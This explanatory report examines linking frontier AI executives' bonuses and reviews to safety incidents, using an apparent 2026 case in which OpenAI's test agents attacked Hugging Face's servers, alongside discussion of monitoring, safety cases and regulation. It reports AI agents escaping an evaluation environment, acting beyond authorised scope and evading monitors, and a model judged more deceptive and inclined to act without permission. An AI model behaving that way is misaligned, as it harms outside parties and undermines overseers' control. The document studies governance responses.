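# Tying executive performance reviews to AI safety incidents

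## What does it mean to tie an executive's review to safety incidents?

A performance review is a periodic judgement of a leader's work that helps decide pay, promotion and continued employment. In a safety-linked review, safety results or safety conduct count towards the outcome. Industrial companies and banks have used versions of this for senior managers. It could also be used at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their executives decide how fast to train a model, how closely to watch it and when to stop a test. A safety-linked review would make those decisions affect the executives' own pay and careers.

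In this report, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, acted outside its authorised scope or got past a safeguard. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The definitions overlap, since a model that gets past a safeguard without doing damage fits both, and the choice of label will matter a good deal once money depends on it.

### The Hugging Face incident

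In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that works through a long task without a person guiding each step.) OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000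 events in the attacker's log and said that the company had gone to law enforcement.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and made it public without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part and wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August, Willison (2026) adds that the company learned it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's staff did spot something wrong on their own network but connected it to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company, emphasizes that delay. A reviewer deciding whether OpenAI's leaders deserve credit for catching the incident would have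 to judge how much it matters.

Warning signs began weeks earlier. The table lists them alongside the main dates, and several come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue | Axios |
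| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; the leaders handling it do not know of the agents' message channel | OpenAI |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | Not For Private Gain |
| 8–13 July | The core of the attack begins, and it peaks from 11 July | Forlini |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Forlini |
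| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report; METR and Redwood publish 91 pages of their own | Forlini |

Neither Forlini nor Axios mentions any change to a leader's pay or position as a result of the incident, so the following discussion of how a review could have used it is hypothetical.

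### From the incident to the bonus

Someone first has to assess what happened, how bad it was, and who could have prevented it. OpenAI said in July that it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of board members. It also brought in METR and Redwood but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reports. That period suits a study of how the agents behaved, but it suits an executive review much less well because it leaves out the alert of 27 June and the response of 5 July, when people at OpenAI could most obviously have acted differently. The published account of those decisions is OpenAI's own.

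The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers and now wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations into the worst ones. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors' initial work concerns models and safeguards. Their assessments could inform an executive's review, but someone would still have to decide whether the executive should have known that a safeguard was weak.

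How the board then factors the assessment into the review matters more than one might expect. Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $1 million, and safety carries a weight of 20%. If she scores zero on safety and meets every other goal, she gets $800,000. But if she beats her other goals by 25%, she gets the full $1 million, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A multiplier prevents this, because the board calculates the bonus on everything else and then cuts it, for example by half. A gate is harsher, because a bad enough safety result cancels the bonus altogether. Many boards prefer to decide the amount case by case, which lets them consider the circumstances but also lets them forgive a bad safety result.

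At OpenAI, the committee that judges safety is separate from the one that would presumably set executive pay. Not For Private Gain notes that the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require the operating company's board to have a compensation committee of independent directors. The Safety and Security Committee, however, belongs to the nonprofit's board. Almost the same people sit on both boards, so information could pass between them easily, but a safety-linked review still needs a formal channel between the two committees.

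Finally, the review affects something the leader cares about, most directly the annual bonus. Equity grants, which are shares or options typically received over several years, can be worth far more, and a board can make the next grant smaller. It can also withhold a promotion or shorten the leader's tenure.

Timing is a problem for all of these, since the facts about an incident often arrive after the money has gone out. Companies have three tools for that:

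- Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after the executive earned it.
- Malus means cancelling deferred pay before the company pays it out.
- Clawback means recovering pay that the executive has already received.

Suppose the invented executive gets half of her 2026 bonus in early 2027 and is due the other half in 2029. If the company discovers in 2028 that an incident on her watch was much worse than it had thought, the board can cancel the second half through malus. Recovering the first half requires a clawback, which she may well fight. Such a delay is realistic, since outside researchers were still finding more activity by suspected OpenAI agents in September, some of it dating from May.

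### What the review would judge

A board can ask whether incidents happened, how good the safety case was, or how the executive handled an incident. It can rate the same person quite differently depending on which question it asks.

Counting incidents gives an outcome measure, a measure of what went wrong. Its attraction is that it tracks the thing people actually want less of. Its trouble starts with the counting. July 2026 could be one incident, or it could be several, because the agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems and, by OpenAI's count, used four accounts on four other services. A bare count also treats unlike events alike. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration; OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens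 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is one incident, as July was on the most generous reading, and hardly anyone would want the two to cost an executive the same. (Had staff found the misconfiguration before the model did, it would have been a near miss.)

The deeper difficulty is that luck can spare a careless leader from serious incidents for several years or give a careful one a bad month. This is why companies also use process measures, which track what people did to prevent, find or fix problems, such as the share of workloads under monitoring or the minutes between an event and its detection. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations in this incident. Measuring monitoring coverage could have shown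 that gap in June, before any harm to Hugging Face.

OpenAI says it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. According to Business Today, it also replayed the recorded July activity through its new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an attack it already knew about. An executive whose bonus depended on such a figure would have a strong incentive to pick a favourable test.

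A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use or stage of development. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the July evaluation, the objective might have been that no agent could reach an outside system. The scope would have been these models in this test environment, with the usual safeguards reduced. Attempts by OpenAI's own staff to break out could have been evidence, and the argument would have had to include reasons to think the staff tried hard enough for the results to be informative. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

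According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers such as a board or regulator then use it. A board can judge an executive on the quality of this document before anything goes wrong, which is an advantage over counting incidents. But the board might end up rewarding fluent writing rather than safety. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

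OpenAI probably had no safety cases to grade in July. As late as 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an aspiration and said that the company was still working on a framework. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

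A fair reviewer would find points for and against OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility one day after making the connection. It also invited outsiders in and published at length, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, stresses that no law required that level of detail. The points against it are the observation in May that did not reach the right leaders and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The caveat about hindsight is reasonable, because a reviewer at the end of the year knows the outcome and the staff on call in June did not. The reviewer should judge whether the decision was sound given what the staff knew, or could easily have found out, that day.

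### How it differs from dismissal, fines and liability

Public debate about accountability tends to conflate several sanctions. A performance review is graded and takes place every year, even when there has been no incident, whereas dismissal is all-or-nothing and a company may have many reasons for it. A review can lead to dismissal, but most of its effect comes from smaller adjustments. A departure alone is also poor evidence that a company held someone to account. OpenAI's head of safety systems, for example, announced his departure days before the attack, so it cannot have been a penalty for it.

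Companies pay their own fines, so executives might lose no money unless the board passes some of the penalty on through their reviews. More than 15 US states have opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and OpenAI would pay any resulting penalty. Executives can also be held personally liable, but a court or regulator decides that under a law and a standard of proof. A board conducting a safety-linked review needs no law or standard of proof, so it can act sooner and on weaker evidence, or choose not to act.

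### Which leader would answer for July?

The head of security is the natural candidate for a review tied to this incident, since the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is whether a model pursues what its developers intend, so the research leaders who trained the model are candidates too. Axios adds that training had in some cases rewarded models for using unintended methods.

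Whoever ran evaluations also shares responsibility. OpenAI deliberately tested the models without its product safeguards to see the most they could do, and it resumed testing on 7 July after an incomplete repair. A safety leader might have insisted on monitoring, if they had the authority. Each of these people could say, with some justification, that a colleague made the decisive mistake.

That leaves the chief executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. No chief executive reads every alert, and it would be odd to cut Sam Altman's pay because of an on-call engineer's conclusion on a Saturday in June. The failure in May was different because one team had seen the agents' behaviour, yet the leaders responding to the July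 outage did not understand what was going on. Whoever manages both departments is responsible for a gap between them, so the case for including the chief executive seems strongest there. Reviewing all five leaders on a shared result would avoid the quarrel over blame, but each leader's own conduct would count for less.

### More safety, or fewer reports

Supporters expect that tying reviews to safety incidents will lead executives to invest more in safety. Safety measures have immediate drawbacks. OpenAI said that its emergency controls in July slowed research. An executive rewarded only for progress has a strong incentive to avoid such delays and little incentive to reduce the risk to Hugging Face. If part of her bonus also depended on safety incidents, she would have more reason to stop an evaluation on 27 June.

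Sceptics expect the same bonus to lead to concealment, whether by not looking for incidents, not recording them, downgrading them or not disclosing them. Companies have the opportunity to do this. WYSO reports that US developers have little legal obligation to disclose such events systematically, and that California's reporting law sets a high threshold. The attack on Hugging Face was difficult to hide because Hugging Face had its own detection system and its own website. OpenAI disclosed the compromise of its internal systems even though there was no such victim, but it gave few details and involved no outside investigators.

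Under both expectations, the number of recorded incidents will fall after a company introduces the link, so a falling count cannot show which is right. Better evidence would be whether serious harm, which is hard to hide, also falls, whether staff keep reporting near misses, and how often someone outside the company is the first to report an incident.

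## What do frontier developers and the rules on them ask of senior leaders today?

OpenAI has come closest, at least in public, to announcing a safety-linked review. On 28 September 2026, ten weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it published initial guidelines for the safety cases that developers should prepare before continuing a frontier training run. Most of the guidelines are technical, but one concerns managers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the senior people in charge of a run, such as the research lead or research vice-president, should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take both into account. OpenAI hopes that training teams will then push for safety and alignment work themselves.

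The choice of people is sensible. A company presumably judges its head of safety on safety already, whereas a research lead succeeds mainly by producing better models, so changing the research lead's review would alter more behaviour. The examples leave out the chief executive, although he, more than anyone else, should answer for the gap between departments that caused the warning in May to be lost.

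The recommendation concerns the safety case and the response, not the number of incidents. A research lead whose model escaped could still get a good review if the team stopped the run quickly and reported what happened. But a board could read "answer for the safety case" in at least two ways. It could ask whether the argument was sound when the research lead made it, or whether it turned out to be true. On the second reading, any incident that the safety case had ruled out would count against the lead, and the board would again be punishing outcomes.

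IT之家's account mentions no consequence for a bad review, such as losing part of a bonus, deferred pay or a clawback. The recommendation could still be effective, but a company could also satisfy it by adding one paragraph on safety to an already long review form.

It is also unclear whether the link OpenAI announced is in force. OpenAI said it was starting to implement the guidelines as a whole, and IT之家 reports that it expected to keep adjusting them. There is no public example of a leader's review that came out differently because of the link. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and conceded that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A reviewer would therefore have to grade a leader's safety case before the company has settled what a good one looks like.

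The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. They do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, so a research lead could argue that the recommendation would not have applied to that incident, the larger of the two. It would clearly cover the smaller incident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet.

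### Vetoes, alerts and records

OpenAI also recommends that several senior leaders examine each safety case and that each be able to veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists these leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He likes having many vetoes but would give some to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that they are not all held by people at one level of management.

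At OpenAI, three people can veto a run, but the recommendation on performance reviews mentions only those in charge of the run. A head of safety who approved a weak safety case would face no penalty under that recommendation, although an ordinary review might catch the mistake. The research lead both approves the run and is accountable for it, which is reasonable as long as someone else is willing to veto it.

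Under another guideline, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The leader would not have to make that decision, and so would not be tempted to let a promising run continue. The pause would not have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff looked at the alert and let the evaluation go on. That was a failure of judgement rather than inattention, and judgement is what a review is supposed to examine.

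The reviewer needs records that the leader cannot alter afterwards. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof transcripts of what agents did, for instance in storage where data can be written once and never edited. thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff imagine before the run that it has gone wrong and explain why. If an engineer had predicted the failure and the research lead had read the prediction, the lead could hardly claim a year later that the problem was clear only in hindsight.

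An executive's performance review depends on which incidents reach the reviewer. OpenAI's guidelines call for escalating misalignment incidents by severity. thezvi objects that an event should count as an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something it should not do, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Under his definition, leaders would have many more incidents to answer for, most of them harmless. That is better for learning but probably worse for a bonus formula that counts incidents, because closer monitoring would make a lab look more dangerous.

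By 18 November, OpenAI had moved from recommending safety cases to saying it had introduced them. In its account of how it manages risk from training to deployment, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group may review its determinations and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The word "may" leaves both checks optional. The passage does not mention the research lead or the vice-president, or what happens to either of them after a bad decision. The November post confirms that leaders now have safety cases to answer for, but not that their performance reviews depend on them.

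OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned to release next, after its researchers raised concerns, which is evidence that someone at the company can stop a release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission. Which executive made the decision is not public, nor is whether anyone's performance review improved as a result. Ideally one did, because a safety-linked review that can only reduce pay gives leaders little reason to accept the loss from holding back a model.

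### Who can say no, and who answers for yes

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, defines control as requiring somebody who can spot serious trouble, object to the decision, halt the system and roll it back, and who would face some consequence for not acting. Most governance documents deal with the first four conditions. A safety-linked performance review is one way to meet the fifth. McKee wants a named person on every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, and a supervisor with the authority to stop the system. He also wants developers to publish how long they take to build something alongside how long they take to check it.

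He argues that one laboratory can start alone. Almost all of the fifty older control mechanisms he examined began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is some encouragement for a board that worries about moving first, though it shows only how the rules began, not how much they achieved.

By McKee's test, OpenAI relies heavily on committees and names few responsible individuals. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but that could mean Sam Altman alone or a dozen people. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said the framework is out of date and that it is rewriting it, so the division of responsibilities may change.

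A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties. It serves as both the company's published framework under California law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. Two of its provisions would help a reviewer. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurred and a leader carried on anyway, the board would have a clear case. OpenAI also keeps an incident response plan, under which its teams establish the severity, root cause and scope of an incident. OpenAI "may", "if needed", conduct a retrospective that records the lessons. A board that wanted to use incidents in reviews would need a retrospective every time, because executives would otherwise have a reason to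 argue that one wasn't needed.

The framework is also limited in scope, so a leader could comply with it fully and still preside over events like those of July. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

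People also change jobs before the results of their decisions are known. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 Sandhini Agarwal chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotated every year. It also reports that OpenAI moved one head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, to other work in July 2024, and that his successor had left the role by the following April to become an intern on a healthcare team. Rotation has advantages, since a new chair may question what the last one had come to accept. But a one-year term ends at about the time of the first annual review, well before anyone knows whether the chair's riskier recommendations were sound. Deferring some pay is the natural remedy, because the company can still withhold it after the person has moved on.

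OpenAI's reporting lines raise another difficulty. In July 2026, days before the attack, it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Jain, then the interim head of safety systems, reports to her (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes the memo to staff). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained that faster training and shorter release cycles had made coordination on safety harder than ever. A good argument for the merger is that safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about problems sooner. However, if "head of safety" in the September guidelines means Jain, then the person with the safety veto reports to a research vice-president, one of the roles that OpenAI wants to hold responsible for training runs. It therefore matters who reviews Jain's performance, because a veto is weaker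 if using it annoys the person who decides the holder's bonus.

### Anthropic's officer and its deadlines

Anthropic comes closer to making a named person responsible for safety. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of making sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy, he and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and he received staff's reports that the company had broken its own rules. If Anthropic wanted to tie an executive's performance review to safety, it would therefore know whose review to use. But like Glaese at OpenAI, Kaplan also has an interest in releasing models, because he is chief science officer.

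According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shares it with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial interest in the company and will eventually appoint a majority of its directors. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These arrangements would give a board much of the information it needs for a safety-linked review, including some that executives might prefer to withhold.

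Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates. It calls the goals a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline should make departments cooperate on work they would otherwise put off. Every full-time employee, the board and the Trust receive the unredacted version. The October edition includes goals to have comprehensive central records of critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. AI systems would search the records for worrying behaviour by people or models.

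Anthropic's safety and security goals would make decent process measures for an executive's bonus, but the record so far shows why a board should be careful with them. Anthropic finished its goal on internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) more than two months early. Its automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. In May, the company moved a deadline for experimental security projects from the middle of that month to the end of September because it preferred to spend the resources on more basic improvements. It retired a goal on checking training data against its principles for the model after the extra check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

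All of these decisions may well have been right, but the company itself set the goals, changed them and judged whether it had met them. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. That promise is fairly easy to keep while only reputation is at stake, but it would be harder to keep if a vice-president stood to lose $200,000 on 15 May. The Roadmap does not mention pay or performance reviews, and it assigns its goals to the company without naming a leader responsible for each.

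### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers have published less about who is accountable. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, leaves it to the company's leadership to approve a model, request more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks but does not tie their pay to the result. None of the three documents links a leader's pay or performance review to safety.

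Silence in a safety framework is weak evidence about what happens in private. A manager at Google may well have safety goals in her review that nobody outside has seen. For Alphabet and Meta there is a second place to look, since listed companies have to disclose how they pay their top officers, but those rules cover only a handful of people and the head of an AI laboratory may not be among them. At Meta the question is slightly comic at the very top. Mark Zuckerberg has long drawn a salary of one dollar and controls most of the votes, so it is hard to see what a disappointed board would take from him. (Microsoft, which also trains models, does tie part of its senior leaders' pay to cybersecurity.)

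*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2024 by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, sets out seven criteria for grading frameworks from A to F, along with 21 more specific indicators. One criterion, compliance, concerns whether a company's people will follow the framework. Its indicators include incentives, ownership, monitoring and oversight. Incentives belong there because a framework can assign every task to someone and still fail if that person is better off ignoring it.

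Later graders have mostly not examined executive pay. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. The governance criteria include risk owners, audit, board oversight and culture. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave no company better than a C+ overall in its AI Safety Index that year. These low marks don't show how executives are paid, because a company could raise its score considerably by naming risk owners and appointing an auditor without changing any bonus. Graders who work from public documents would have trouble noticing that bonuses had stayed the same.

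### What the rules require

European rules come closest to tying executive performance reviews to AI safety incidents. Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign.

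That chapter commits a signatory to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. It also describes an arrangement that would satisfy the commitment:

- A committee of the board, or another suitably independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and this person must not also run research or products.
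- Somebody, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the system works.

OpenAI's recommendation on reviews fits the second of these, since it holds research leaders accountable for their own runs. The rule about the monitoring executive is harder to reconcile with Glaese's title, vice-president of research and safety, which combines roles that the drafters wanted to keep separate. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring job to someone else, and the Code allows for differences between companies.

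The Code also asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Among the signs it lists are incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessment. This is the only passage in the rules discussed here that deals directly with incentives inside the company. It does not mention bonuses, set a minimum share of pay or require deferral. A safety-linked review for a research lead would qualify, and ending evaluators' bonuses for on-time model launches arguably would too. A regulator could cite the passage in a complaint about a company's incentives, but would struggle to prove a breach.

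The Code binds the company that signs it, and the AI Act's fines also fall on the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the internal governance that makes sure people follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share those concerns with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a senior leader to claim at review time that nobody told her. The law still places its penalties, up to $1 million per violation, on the developer.

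SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. OpenAI put its recommendation on performance reviews in a blog post, which it can ignore. If it moved the same sentence into the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it could be fined for ignoring it. A million-dollar fine would be trivial for OpenAI, but a public finding that its executives had escaped the reviews it promised would be embarrassing. However, lawyers will advise against promising anything in a document that the attorney general can enforce.

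California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. He also alleged that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company would have a good answer to the accountability allegation if it could produce several years of performance reviews in which leaders lost money for unsafe decisions.

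New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 generally allows. An earlier text, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, though its fines also fell on the company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as state laws that place duties on AI companies, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

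Six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 alongside President Trump, who described it as morally binding. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Although individual executives signed it, the commitments concern what the companies will do, and nobody can enforce them in court. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when agreeing to let four outside organisations assess its safety controls, as ITPro reports. A board committee of this kind could also advise on executives' bonuses, though the signatories did not promise that.

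Federal agencies published more detailed operational guidance in October, in the form of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Under one of them, a developer should start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). This is broader than OpenAI's guidelines because it includes evaluations. It would have required senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after an incomplete repair. But "senior leadership" is as vague as "OpenAI Leadership", and an executive can be sincerely satisfied and still be wrong. The agencies also ask developers to share near misses with them voluntarily, which would give a board a record outside the company to compare with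 what its executives had reported internally.

### Proposals for new law

Around 1 December 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site citing TechCrunch. Anthropic had earlier given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a framework on that subject, arguing that automated AI research could outrun both safety work and government. A few hours after Amodei presented his proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit.

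As InfoCom describes them, both sets of proposals concern how fast and how far companies may go. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce its limits, and a duty to "show adequate safeguards" would presumably fall on the company, like the other duties. The proposals could easily require a named executive to show that the safeguards are adequate and answer for that claim, but InfoCom reports no such requirement from either company.

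Wiblin is much more hostile to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately and that somebody leaked. Under it, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. Oddly, the bill requires personal approval from the official who wants to stop a model, but not from the executive who wants to train it. The draft would also prevent states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. A board could still run a safety-linked review without such state laws, but it would depend more on what its own executives chose to tell it.

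## How would a safety-linked review change an executive's choices?

Frontier developers don't have results to show yet, so predictions about a safety-linked review must rest on economic theory, psychology experiments and arithmetic. The theory starts from the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the board) hires an agent (the executive) to act on its behalf, but it can't watch everything she does, and she doesn't want exactly what it wants. For example, the board isn't present when a research lead decides whether to spend another week on containment tests, and sees only what happens afterwards.

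The board can respond by paying for results. But results depend partly on luck, so the executive bears a risk and will want higher pay in return. Much of the older theory is about how strong an incentive can get before the extra effort stops being worth the extra pay.

It isn't obvious who the principal is at a frontier developer. Shareholders want a return, while OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust have a mission. Outsiders who might suffer from an incident, as Hugging Face did in July, have no say in executives' bonuses. The theory takes the principal's wishes as given, so if a board cares little about outsiders, even a review that perfectly serves the board's wishes will produce too little safety.

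### Speed and safety compete for attention

The older theory implied that employers should use incentive pay widely, yet many employees get a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain this by pointing out that most jobs involve several tasks, and that paying for one of them draws attention away from the rest. Their opening example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no exam measures well.

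A small case with invented numbers shows how this could work for a research lead who divides her effort between speed, e₁, and safety, e₂. Her effort costs her

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

in tiredness, lost evenings and so on. The first part means that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the one before. The second part, when k is above zero, means that hard work on one task makes the other more tiring as well, because both draw on the same attention. She earns b₁ for each unit of speed and b₂ for each unit of safety, or b₁·e₁ + b₂·e₂ altogether.

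She adds effort to each task until the last unit costs her as much as it pays. That gives two equations, b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁, and solving them for safety gives

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²).

If the answer is negative, she does no safety work at all. The table sets k at 0.5.

| Pay for speed (b₁) | Pay for safety (b₂) | Effort on speed (e₁) | Effort on safety (e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
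| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Raising the pay for safety from nothing to 0.5 doesn't change the executive's choices. Her day is already full of work on speed, so she won't put any effort into safety unless the first unit earns her more than 0.5. A board that gave safety a small weight and saw no improvement might conclude that executives don't respond to incentives, when the weight was just too small to reach that threshold.

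The threshold is k·b₁, so it rises with the reward for speed. If that reward doubles because the company is about to go public, a safety bonus of 0.6 that used to be enough no longer is.

A weight below the threshold can be worse than none. Her safety rating will vary for reasons that have nothing to do with her, so she will want compensation for the uncertainty. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing any incentive. At a weight of 0.3, the company would pay that cost and get no safety effort in return.

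An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or, as in the last row of the table, by paying less for whatever competes with it. With lower pay for both tasks, the lead does as much safety work as she did for 0.6, but the company loses a lot of speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an essential task is impossible to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no incentives. They use this to explain why remodelling contracts seldom include a penalty for late completion, even though delays are common and miserable. A builder hurrying to avoid the penalty would skimp on care that the homeowner can't specify in the contract.

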